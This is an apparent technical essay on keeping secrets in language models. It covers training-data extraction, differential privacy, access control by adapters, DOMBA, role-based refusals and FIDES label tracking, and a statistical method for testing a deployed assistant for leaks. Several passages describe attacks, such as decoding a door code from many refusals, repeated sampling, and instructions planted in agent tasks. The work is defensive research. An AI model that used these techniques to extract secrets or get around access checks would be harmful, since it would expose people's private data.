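A novel that anyone can buy isn't a secret, and extracting one raises questions of copyright. It is also unusually easy for a model to memorise. *Unmasking the Secret Code* summarises earlier work that links verbatim recovery to repetition in the training data. A famous novel presumably occurs there many times, in copies and quotations, while the archivist's email occurs once. The experiment shows how much text can survive in the weights, and that a refusal doesn't prove the text is absent, but it is little help in estimating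 the chance of extracting any particular email.

Cooper and colleagues measured how much text the weights hold, including text an attacker could not extract. They took books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and paired each with a later book by the same author. They removed older quotations from the later book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* prequel, and used the probability the model gave to its most likely remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of one thriller.

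The probability thresholds for counting a passage as memorised were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ therefore counts as memorised, but an attacker sampling a thousand answers a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable only if it is memorised and will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable.

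Someone who can only sample text cannot extract the other passages. Someone with the weights and a list of candidates might still benefit, because she can compute each candidate's probability without waiting for the model to produce it. For a phone number, the list has only ten million entries.

### Copies that don't match word for word

A search for exact matches can also miss most of the training text that a model reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage that the model had no chance of producing verbatim under the sampling rule in use, but an 86% chance of producing with at most five tokens changed.

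Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that string matching misses more of the training data a model reproduces when meaning matters more than wording. They studied the data that developers use late in training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, which many companies keep secret. They had OLMo 2 13B generate text and compared it with the 939,000 examples from one stage of this training. In one case the model produced a maths problem from the training data, with the same question and solution but different wrong options. It scored 0.99 on embedding similarity, which compares meaning, but 0.70 on string similarity, where the usual threshold for a match is 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts such reproduction by at least a factor of ten.

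That estimate doesn't subtract the kind of baseline that Cooper and colleagues ask for. A model that has learned what school maths problems look like will probably produce near copies of some it never saw. Barbero and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by testing whether the output was useful. They trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and on most benchmarks it did roughly as well as one trained on the real data, though it was noticeably worse at following precise instructions. A competitor would therefore have most of what it wanted, whether or not the copies were exact. The extraction method worked because users of open models control the input format, which commercial services normally don't allow.

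Suppressing exact copies of training data may not suppress outputs that are close to it in meaning. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a weak intervention inside a model reduced verbatim reproduction, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The paper notes that closeness in meaning doesn't by itself show that the training data leaked.

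### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the counterfactual test into a requirement on the training procedure. Let A be the procedure, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually enforce these limits with DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. DP-SGD caps each example's contribution to a step, then adds random noise to the total.

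The guarantee holds for every inference model, because anything the attacker does starts from the trained model. If she would guess the archivist's number with probability q from a model trained without the email, her probability with the email is at most e^ε × q + δ. With ε = 2 and δ close to zero, a probability of one in ten million rises to at most 7.4 in ten million, and an attacker who thinks there is an even chance that the email was in the training data can become at most 88% sure that it was. These limits apply even if she has the weights, knows all the other emails and invents a better decoder ten years from now. Dwork and Naor's impossibility result doesn't rule out this guarantee, because the guarantee limits the difference between what an attacker can infer from the two trained models, not the total she can learn from either.

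Differential privacy doesn't protect facts that an attacker could learn without the protected record. For example, an assistant trained with it may still reveal that a head archivist probably lives in a particular village, because her colleagues' emails are enough to suggest it.

Differential privacy also gives little protection to facts that many records share. If ε is 2 for one email, it is 80 for forty emails together, and e⁸⁰ is so large that the formula no longer excludes anything. A model may still fail to learn a fact that appears in all forty, but differential privacy would not guarantee this.

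The definition of a record therefore matters as much as ε. If the protected unit is an email, someone who sends the same news to forty colleagues has a weaker guarantee, with an ε forty times as large. The company could choose a larger unit, such as everything one person has written. That still wouldn't protect the archivist's number if forty colleagues had passed it on, because each colleague is a separate unit.

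### Hiding what a record contains

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, argue that differential privacy protects the wrong thing for many text collections. Most of an email isn't secret, and a company may not mind people knowing that its head archivist gave someone her phone number, as long as they can't find out the number.

One definition of confidentiality compares the real dataset with one in which a blank replaces the secret. Training keeps the secret confidential if the formula for differential privacy holds for these two datasets. A company that blanked out every secret in its emails before training would achieve perfect confidentiality, with ε and δ both zero. Its training would not satisfy differential privacy, because the model could still learn from the rest of each email and reveal that the email was in the training data.

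The definition resembles the two-run form of noninterference and, like it, misses secrets that can be inferred from other data. If the company blanks out the archive code but keeps the email in which the facilities manager mentions changing it on 5 October, an employee who knows that he uses the date as the code can still work out 0510. Zhao and colleagues offer a group version that covers several related secrets, but the company would have to know that the date belongs in the group.

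In practice, the company would use software to find the secrets, and the software would miss some. Zhao and colleagues' method, confidentially redacted training, allows for this. It first blanks out repeated sentences, then anything a detector recognises as secret. A second, more cautious detector flags sentences that might still contain a secret. The method uses DP-SGD to train the model on the flagged sentences and any that contain a blank, and ordinary training for the rest. A secret that both detectors miss has no protection in the worst case.

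The Bayesian version of the definition takes the attacker's prior as a parameter. Instead of one fixed secret, it considers a secret drawn from a distribution μ, which describes what the attacker believes before seeing the model. If the detector misses a fraction γ of the secrets drawn from μ, redaction improves the guarantee from ε to

ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

Suppose the attacker doesn't know the archivist's number or how she wrote it, and the detector would catch 99% of the possibilities the attacker considers. With ε = 2 and γ = 0.01, the new value is 0.06, so any probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.06 instead of 7.4. If the attacker already suspects one particular number, written out in words that the detector doesn't recognise, μ contains only that possibility, γ is 1 and redaction doesn't help. The guarantee from differential privacy is the same whatever the attacker already knows.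 The much smaller value here depends on the company's assumptions about the attacker, and it holds only if they are correct.

### What a private model costs

VaultGemma is an open-weight model with a billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy and released in 2025. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document spans several units. Google's sampling could repeat a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a phone number in a document that appeared seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the limit on an attacker's chance of guessing the number is about 12%, up from 7.4 in ten million for a single appearance.

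That is only the mathematical worst case. Google tested the model on roughly a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some of its training data.

Private training considerably reduces a model's usefulness. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of the same size. Some of this gap may come from other improvements in Gemma 3. Google considers VaultGemma roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

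Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models state false things in place of what they failed to learn, rather than simply leaving it out. They had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the check supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, a differentially private model, and about 50% of those from three non-private Gemma models. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although it was released in 2019 and could not have seen the real articles, which date from after 2020. VaultGemma had probably seen them in training.

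A smaller experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests why. They trained a GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, but with ε of 13 or less it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. This shows that noise can keep a model from learning facts that nobody needed to protect. The thresholds don't carry over to a model like VaultGemma, because the experiment used only five facts at each frequency and little other data, and DP-SGD works better with very large batches.

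A company could save money by starting with an ordinary model and using DP-SGD only to train it further on the company's emails. The emails would then have a privacy guarantee, but the original training data would not. The extra training might also achieve little. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J this way on recent articles about AI, with ε = 8, its accuracy on those topics did not improve.

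### Learning from data while revealing nothing about it

Villa and colleagues argue that the conflict is fundamental, because a model can't both tell cats from dogs and pass their membership game. If someone changes the labels on the training pictures one at a time, and no single change makes a noticeable difference to the model, then ten thousand changes won't either, provided the tiny differences don't add up. By then every cat has the label "dog", yet the model is the same, so it can't have learned anything from the labels.

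This argument does not apply to differential privacy, because the differences that individual records make to the model add up. With ε = 2 for each picture, ten thousand pictures can change the model completely, and it can learn whatever many of them have in common. The conflict remains for patterns that appear in only a few records. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when rare cases make up much of the data, a model has to memorise some individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. The errors that Ramesh and colleagues found fit this result.

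Most rare facts aren't secret, so a developer could try to protect only the ones that are. Villa and colleagues list three ways to do this: treat secret data differently during training, remove it before training, or stop the finished model from revealing it. Zhao and colleagues combine the first two. The third leaves the secret in the weights, and an attacker can infer a secret number by noticing that the model avoids it.

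All three require someone to recognise which data are secret, and Villa and colleagues describe this as one more classification problem. Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, suggest a way to narrow the search. Any useful model predicts some of its training text correctly, so they look at how many users wrote each predicted phrase and how probable it is under a model trained only on public data. Many users write "thank you very much", and any model gives it a high probability. Someone should look at a phrase if it comes from one user and the company's model predicts it confidently, but the public model gives it a very low probability.

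This method would probably catch the archivist's home number if she had sent it once, but if forty colleagues had passed it on, it would look like a common phrase. Nothing in the facilities manager's email of 5 October, which mentions that he has just changed the archive code, would trigger either this method or a detector for phone numbers and passwords.

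## One model serving users with different privileges

The archivist and the receptionist use the same assistant, and the company wants only one of them to get the door code from it. Let D be all the data within the assistant's reach, whether in its context, its files or its weights, and let D_u be the part that user u may read. Suppose two versions of the data, D and D′, differ only in things that u may not read, so that D_u = D′_u. Then for every input x and every observation o, the company wants

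Pr(o | x, D) = Pr(o | x, D′)

This is noninterference with secret and permitted data defined separately for each user. If the code changes from 4821 to 7314, the archivist's replies may change, but the receptionist's must not. The user's identity has to come from a login, because otherwise anyone could gain the archivist's privileges by claiming to work in the archive.

### Keeping restricted data away from the model

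The company could train one model for each level of privilege, using only data that users at that level may read. The receptionist's model would never have processed the archive code, so its replies to her couldn't vary with the code, and the contractor's decoder would have nothing to detect.

Training many full models is expensive, so developers often train adapters instead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and software can switch adapters between requests. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues divide a company's data into domains, each containing records that require the same credentials, and train an adapter for each domain. A login system outside the model attaches a list of permitted domains to each query, and the software activates only the matching adapters. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and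 Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a similar system called AdapterSwap.

Jayaraman and colleagues call such a mechanism correct if every answer comes only from the original weights and the adapters for the user's own domains. Engineers can verify this by checking how the software routes data and queries, without reading any answers. The text of the answers then satisfies noninterference, provided that the original weights were not trained on restricted data.

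Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. Activating more than two adapters at once severely degraded the models, and merging adapters in advance reduced quality as their number grew. Training a separate adapter for each combination of domains worked best, but ten domains allow up to 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer.

A company can also leave its documents out of training and have a search engine copy relevant ones into the context when someone asks a question. If the engine searches only files that the receptionist may read, her context never contains the code. The engine shouldn't rank all the files and then remove the forbidden ones. Stefan Büttcher and Charles Clarke showed in 2005 that such a search can leak information about the forbidden files, because they affect statistics used in the ranking, such as how many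 files contain a word.

### An audit score that can miss a leak

Software can contain mistakes, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose a test. An auditor logs in as a user with access to a domain and asks questions about it, then logs in as a user without access and asks the same questions. The access advantage is

average score of the answers with access − average score of the answers without access

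where the score might be the share of correct answers. They consider a gap of more than 0.2 in exact accuracy sufficient to infer that access control is working.

The company needs to know how good the answers are without access, but the gap measures only how much access improves them. Suppose an assistant always gives archivists the right door code and gives it to receptionists 40% of the time. The gap is 0.6, three times the threshold, yet a receptionist who asks once has a 40% chance of opening the door.

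The gap can also be small when nothing leaks. One of the five datasets in the published version of Jayaraman and colleagues' study consisted of medical questions, which they divided into ten domains by similarity. The gap was close to zero because an adapter for one domain did about as well on questions from the other domains, even though the adapters were as separate as in the other datasets.

Their other measure uses membership inference. The auditor activates one domain's adapter and tries to tell that domain's training records from another domain's. On four datasets, the active domain's record looked more like training data than the other domain's record in 93% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the attack. This is good evidence that the system as a whole separates the domains, but a small leak would barely change the score. If one forbidden record in a hundred had leaked so completely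 that it looked like training data, a perfect score would fall only to 99.5%.

Both measures compare users with different access. To check noninterference for the receptionist, an auditor would have to stay logged in as her and change the code.

### DOMBA: two models that limit each other

A model that learns from only one department's documents may not learn much. Differential privacy does little to protect a larger collection, because a department's secrets often appear in many of its documents. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes a way to learn from all departments' documents while limiting what each user can extract.

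Suppose the company trains model M₁ on documents from half of its departments, including the archive, and model M₂ on documents from the other half, including the front desk. Both learn how people at the company write, but only M₁ learns the archive code. When the receptionist asks a question, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and software combines the two sets of probabilities.

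Simply averaging the two models' probabilities would reveal too much. Suppose the text so far is "The archive code starts with", the correct digit is 4, and the vocabulary contains only the ten digits. M₁ gives 4 a probability of 91% and every other digit 1%, while M₂ gives every digit 10%. The average for 4 is 50.5%.

DOMBA first converts each probability into a relative probability, which measures how much a token stands out from a typical one:

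relative probability of t = p(t) / geometric mean of p over all tokens

In M₁ the geometric mean is 1.57%, so the relative probability is 58 for the digit 4 and 0.64 for each other digit. In M₂ the relative probability is 1 for every digit. For each token, DOMBA takes the smaller of the two values, which is 1 for the digit 4 and 0.64 for the others, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. The digit 4 gets a probability of 14.9%, and each other digit gets 9.5%.

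The archivists need a version that can output the code, so the company takes a copy of M₂, which wasn't trained on archive documents, and trains it on them. Both models now give 4 a high probability, so the combination does too. The company builds a version for each access level this way, training a copy of whichever model lacked that level's documents.

Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as its relative probability in one model divided by its relative probability in another. In the example, the digit 4 has an exposure of 58 in M₁ over M₂, but only 1.5 in the combination over M₂. They prove that any combination of two models must give some token at least a certain exposure over one of them. Taking the smaller relative probability ensures that no token's exposure exceeds this minimum. The minimum is 1.5 in the example, and it gets closer to 1 the more the two models agree on most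 tokens.

An exposure of 1.5 doesn't satisfy noninterference, though. The receptionist learns little from a single answer, but the contractor could ask for the first digit a thousand times. If the model answers 4 with probability 14.9% and each other digit with probability 9.5%, 4 would be the most common answer more than 99% of the time.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on a small language model from 2018, chosen because it was unlikely to already know the restricted material. They used 22,742 reviews of 50 films, treating each film as an access level, and 10,829 recipes in ten classes. The secrets were actors' names and ingredients typical of one class. The table gives the results after two passes over the training data.

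| Measure | One model for everything | Separate models | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, recipes | 15.6 | 27.9 | 16.9 |
| Perplexity, film reviews | 41.6 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| Secret inference attack, recipes | 0.81 | – | 0.54 |
| Secret inference attack, film reviews | 0.83 | – | 0.62 |
| Canary score, recipes | 14.5 | – | 2.9 |
| Canary score, film reviews | 28.0 | – | 2.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that its users may read, so lower is better. DOMBA's perplexity was close to that of a single model trained on everything, and far lower than that of separate models. In the inference attack, an attacker tries to distinguish real secrets from similar decoys, and random guessing scores 0.5. The canary score is in bits, as in the test with the spare locker code. A planted phrase that the model hasn't memorised should score about 1.

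The highest exposure Segal and colleagues observed for DOMBA was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for plain averaging. The inference attack still did somewhat better than chance, especially on films, possibly in part because some actors appear in several films, so both models had learned about them.

DOMBA assumes that the two halves of the company share no secrets. If someone in the other half had also put the archive code in an email, both models would have learned it, and taking the smaller value would not hide it. Departments that share secrets therefore have to go in the same half. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations can divide their departments this way, but they haven't tested this. DOMBA also has to run two models for every answer.

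### Refusing according to role

It takes less work to leave the secret in the context or weights and rely on the model to withhold it from users who shouldn't have it. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, measured how reliably models decide whom to refuse. They took 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. A model received a question, the user's role and permissions, and the structure of the database. It had to write a database query if the role permitted one and refuse otherwise.

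They compared three designs. In the first, a single model decides whether to refuse and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the user's permissions. Neither of these designs used worked examples in the prompt. In the third, extra training on examples from Spider teaches a model to decide by itself. The table shows F1 scores for refusals, which combine the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. A perfect score is 1.

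| Model and collection | Single model | With a checker | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Spider | 0.80 | 0.88 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), Spider | 0.83 | 0.88 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BIRD | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), BIRD | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
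| Mistral 7B, BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The checker helped every model in the table, but when the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did better on both collections without it. Extra training worked well on Spider but carried over poorly to BIRD. Every design did worse with long permission lists. On BIRD, the score for GPT-4o-mini with a checker fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones.

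An F1 score also makes the designs look safer than they are. GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored 0.88 on Spider but let through about one in seven forbidden questions, even though none was written to evade the rules. These models are small or old, and current ones would probably do better.

Klisura and colleagues determined the correct decisions with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each question needs with those the role may read. A company that keeps its secrets in a database can run the same kind of check on every query instead of relying on a model's judgment. The model's refusals matter more for emails and memos, where no such check is available.

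A refusal score can't detect inferential disclosure. If the receptionist may read the dates on which codes changed but not the codes, telling her that a code changed on 5 October counts as a correct decision, even if she can infer from the date that the code is 0510. Refusing to give her the code also counts as correct, even if the wording of the refusal varies with the code. The wording couldn't vary that way in this study, because the models saw the structure of the databases but not their contents, but it could with an assistant that has the code in its context.

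Other methods build the user's role more deeply into the model. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle, user-dependent signal to each query and train the model to give sensitive answers only when the signal marks the user as authorised. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the user's permissions to adjust the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. The paper argues that dividing up the weights is impractical, because it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general abilities without making the model worse.

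Such methods may stop a receptionist who only reads the replies. But they give no guarantee against a decoder, because the secret still affects the computation. Adjusting the model to avoid the code might even create the kind of gap in a list of numbers that the contractor's decoder can detect.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent that tracks restricted data with software outside the model. The software gives every document, message and tool result a label, which can list the people who may read it. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context, so only people on all of the lists may receive it:

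readers of the output = readers of item 1 ∩ readers of item 2 ∩ …

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol. Before the agent sends an email, the software checks that the label permits every recipient.

Label tracking restricts a text according to what the assistant has read, regardless of what the text says or what anyone could infer from it. If the assistant reads the archive file and then writes a page of made-up order numbers for the contractor, a filter that searches for the code would let the page through. Label tracking would restrict the page to archivists, so the contractor would never receive it and couldn't decode anything hidden in it.

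Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, a property weaker than full noninterference that covers data flowing directly into what a tool writes. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something from its decisions. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or message length. They write that ruling out inferences from the agent's decisions would essentially require stopping it from using any tool that might write public data after it has used one that might read secrets.

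FIDES also assumes the user is trustworthy. It is meant to stop outsiders who hide instructions in documents, and it normally checks only the agent's use of tools. To protect the code from the receptionist, the company would also have to check the agent's replies to her, which Costa and colleagues' framework allows.

Labels are often much stricter than necessary. Once the assistant has read the archive file, everything it writes in that conversation is for archivists only, even the canteen's opening hours. If it then reads a personnel file that no archivist may see, nobody may receive its output. The software has to assume that everything in the context affected every answer, because it can't tell which parts did.

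Costa and colleagues measured how much such checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes attempts to plant instructions. Their checks used the lists of readers and also labels that mark untrusted data, which spread in the same way. With the checks, a simple agent using GPT-4o completed 38% of banking tasks, down from 99%, and 20% of tasks in the messaging application Slack, down from 93%. The checks blocked every attack that would have violated the policies, but the test didn't measure what a low-privilege user could infer.

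FIDES reduces this drawback by keeping some data out of the main model's context. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then use a tool to send the contents to someone without reading them itself, so the label on its context stays the same. With checks on, FIDES completed 53% of banking tasks and 48% of Slack tasks, but it did worse than the simple agent on travel tasks, completing 41% compared with 73%.

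Sometimes the main model needs to know something about the data to decide what to do next. FIDES can have a separate model read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may allow a yes-or-no answer to be released because it carries at most one bit. This limit holds however clever the attacker is, but it applies to each answer separately, so a series of answers can still reveal the whole code.

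A company might instead ask a language model to review blocked replies and release the ones that seem harmless. The canteen's opening hours would then get through, but so would the page of order numbers, because the reviewer wouldn't find the code in it. The label check didn't depend on what an attacker can infer, but with a reviewer the company has to assume that no attacker can infer more from a reply than the reviewer notices.

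Costa and colleagues describe a more careful way to relax labels, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. The method identifies which messages influenced a reply and has the model generate the reply again using only those messages. The new reply can have a less strict label because the other messages were not in the context. Restricted data could still affect the new reply by influencing which messages are kept.

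### Entitled to the premises

| Design | Attacker who reads replies | Attacker with a decoder | Employee who combines permitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models or adapters | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Filtering before retrieval | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| DOMBA | mostly stopped | slowed down | not stopped |
| Refusing by role | often stopped | no guarantee | not stopped |
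| Changing activations | perhaps stopped | no guarantee | not stopped |
| Labels, with replies checked | stopped | stopped, except through timing and the agent's decisions | not stopped |

The last column is the same in every row because the receptionist is allowed to know the lobby code and the dates on which both codes changed. Label tracking would even let the assistant work out the archive code for her, because all three facts are labelled "all staff" and the conclusion that the archive code is probably 0510 gets the same label. This is a leak if someone who is allowed to know each premise is not allowed to know the conclusion.

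One could argue that the receptionist may, since she can compare the dates herself and a refusal would only slow her down a little. This argument is convincing when the inference is easy and the facts are in front of her, but less so when the assistant can search ten years of files in a minute, because the effort of finding and combining the facts used to provide some protection.

The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1989. Journalists had asked the FBI for a summary of a man's criminal record and argued that the individual entries were already public. The court ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary because a compiled record affects a person's privacy in a way that papers scattered among courthouses and police stations don't.

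The 2009 US executive order on classified information also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that merits classification and that the individual items don't reveal. By the same reasoning, the archive code is for archivists only, even if someone derives it from facts that all staff are allowed to know.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead evaluates a flow of information by whether it fits the norms under which people shared it. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which people pass it on.

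The two views often agree. Suppose the head archivist's calendar, which all staff can see, shows that she is away every other Thursday, and the parking bills show that she spends those days at a cancer clinic. A facilities clerk who is allowed to read both asks the assistant why she is away. If the company classifies health information as personnel-only, the assistant must not suggest that she is ill. The answer is the same under contextual integrity, because she shared her calendar so that colleagues could plan meetings, and the clerk has the bills so that he can pay them.

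The classification and contextual integrity lead to different results if the personnel manager asks. She is allowed to see health information and to read both records, so the classification permits an answer. But employees give the personnel department medical information for particular purposes, such as arranging sick leave, and the archivist chose not to tell the department anything. Contextual integrity would probably forbid the assistant from working out the archivist's illness from parking bills.

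Classification is easier to enforce than contextual integrity. The company could add a rule that anything the assistant writes after reading both the calendar and the parking bills is for the personnel department only, and label tracking could apply the rule automatically. But someone has to think of the combination in advance, and the rule may block many harmless answers. To apply contextual integrity, the company would have to record why people shared each item and judge whether a new use fits, which reasonable people may disagree about.

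The classification determines who may have the door code, but it isn't enough to keep the code secret. A rule about combinations could stop the assistant from deriving 0510 for the receptionist, but she could still ask for the two dates in separate conversations and compare them herself. To prevent that, the company would have to stop telling staff when codes change, or have the facilities manager choose codes at random.

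## How to test a deployed model for leaks

The company's security officer can use a paired-secret test to check whether the archive assistant leaks the door code. She runs the same assistant with different codes, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether an attacker can tell from the answers which code it holds. She would learn more from this than from the test she based her approval on, in which a tester asked for the code twenty times and was refused each time.

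### Setting up the test

She should begin by writing down five things, because changing any of them can change the result:

- The secret: the whole code, its first digit, or some other fact about it.
- The privileges: what the user under test may learn, such as that the archive room has a code.
- The permitted prompts: which requests the attacker may send, how many, and whether they share a conversation.
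- The observation: the text of the replies, and perhaps also their length and timing.
- The inference model: what the attacker already knows, which decoder they use, and how many practice answers they can collect.

Next she sets up copies of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, files and sampling settings, and gives each copy a different random code. She should invent the codes so that the test doesn't spread the real one.

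The facilities manager's habit of using the date as the code needs a different set-up, because changing only the code would break its link with the date. The officer must instead pick a date at random, derive the code from it as the manager would, and enter both. She also gives the attacker the lobby code and anything else that staff know.

Each attack should start in a fresh conversation, with the assistant's memory of earlier sessions switched off. The officer should also run the copies in random order. If she collected all the answers for codes starting with 7 on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, a decoder could score well just by telling the two versions apart.

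She then trains the decoder on some of the copies and scores it on the others, because it could score well on the training copies by memorising their answers.

The score needs two baselines: chance, which is 10% for a random digit, and the accuracy the attacker could reach without using the assistant. If codes are dates written as day and month, someone who knows this can guess the first digit correctly 33% of the time by always saying 1. A decoder that also scores 33% has found nothing in the answers, even though 33% is far above chance.

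### How many trials

A trial is one complete attack on a random code, in which the attacker collects all the answers allowed and makes one guess. Suppose none of 160 trials reveals the code. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1.9%. The officer can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds less than about 1.9% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

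The 1.9% limit also applies to the 160 direct requests that the eight models tested by Fairoze and colleagues refused, but only as an average over the models. Each model received 20 requests, so the limit for any one model is about 14%. Both calculations treat the requests as independent, although the requests reused five prompts and four secrets. The limits also don't cover an attacker with a decoder.

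Small differences take many more trials to detect. In the distinguishing game between two codes, guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose the officer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a leak that makes the attacker right with probability p. (Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test.) She needs roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

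| Attacker's true accuracy | Advantage | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 190 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 780 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 19,600 |

The formula allows for accuracy below 50% as well as above, because an attacker who is reliably wrong can reverse their guesses. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

In each trial, the officer should give the attacker as many answers as a real attacker could collect. In the earlier example of the word "unfortunately", an attacker who sees one refusal per trial is right 51% of the time, so a test with 500 trials would probably miss the leak. With 400 refusals per trial, the attacker is right about 66% of the time, and about 80 trials are enough to detect the leak, although they require 32,000 refusals in total.

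The tester should also use many different codes. One attack on each of 1,000 codes is more informative than 50 attacks on each of 20, because some codes may be easier to guess than others, and 20 are too few to show how well the attacker would do against a new one.

### The best of many attempts

A thorough tester tries many kinds of request and several decoders, but the best of many results can look like a leak by chance. Eighteen kinds of request and six decoders, roughly the range that Fairoze and colleagues covered, give 108 combinations. Suppose the model leaks nothing and the tester scores each combination on 100 trials of the distinguishing game, where guessing is right 50% of the time. If the scores are independent, the best will be about 62% or 63% on average, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 99.6% chance of flagging at least one combination as a leak.

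One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of combinations, lowering it from 5% to 0.046%. Each combination then needs about 1,900 trials to detect an accuracy of 55%, or some 200,000 trials in all. Dividing the codes into three parts usually takes fewer trials. The officer trains the decoders on the first part, picks the best combination on the second, and scores only that combination on the third, which takes 780 trials. Searching for the best combination is appropriate because real attackers do it too, as long as the final score comes from codes not used in the search.

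### Testing ordinary software in pairs

Researchers have tested ordinary software for noninterference in much the same way. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2015), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues designed simple simulated computers that label every number as public or secret and are meant to keep secrets out of public memory. A testing tool generated random pairs of programs that differed only in secret numbers, ran both programs in each pair, and compared what a low-privilege observer could see at the end. For an early design, it found a pair of four-instruction programs in which one had a secret 0 where the other had a secret 1. Each program stored a public number at the address given by its secret, so anyone who saw where the number was stored could work out the secret.

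The time the tool needed to find a bug depended heavily on how it generated random programs. The kind of request matters for an assistant too, so a test that samples only typical requests may miss a leak. The tool also shrank each failing pair to a minimal example, which made the cause easier to see. An operator can likewise shorten a leaking request until the leak disappears, although each shorter version needs its own trials.

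Hriţcu and colleagues also found that checking conditions on individual steps could be much more effective than comparing only the final states. An operator who can see the model's probabilities can do something similar by comparing them token by token under two codes, without waiting for the sampled text to differ. But nearly every request will show a tiny difference, so she still has to measure whether an attacker who sees only text could use it.

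Ordinary tests can miss such leaks because the program is doing what its author intended. *HyperGI* (Mesecan, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that takes the three sides of a triangle, one of them secret, and reports what type of triangle it is. If a user enters 3 and 4 and the program correctly answers "isosceles", she knows that the secret side is 3 or 4. The paper uses hypertests, which repeat the same public input with different secrets, and found leaks in all three small programs it tested, in less than two hours each. Two standard tools that feed a program unusual inputs and watch for crashes found none in 320 hours.

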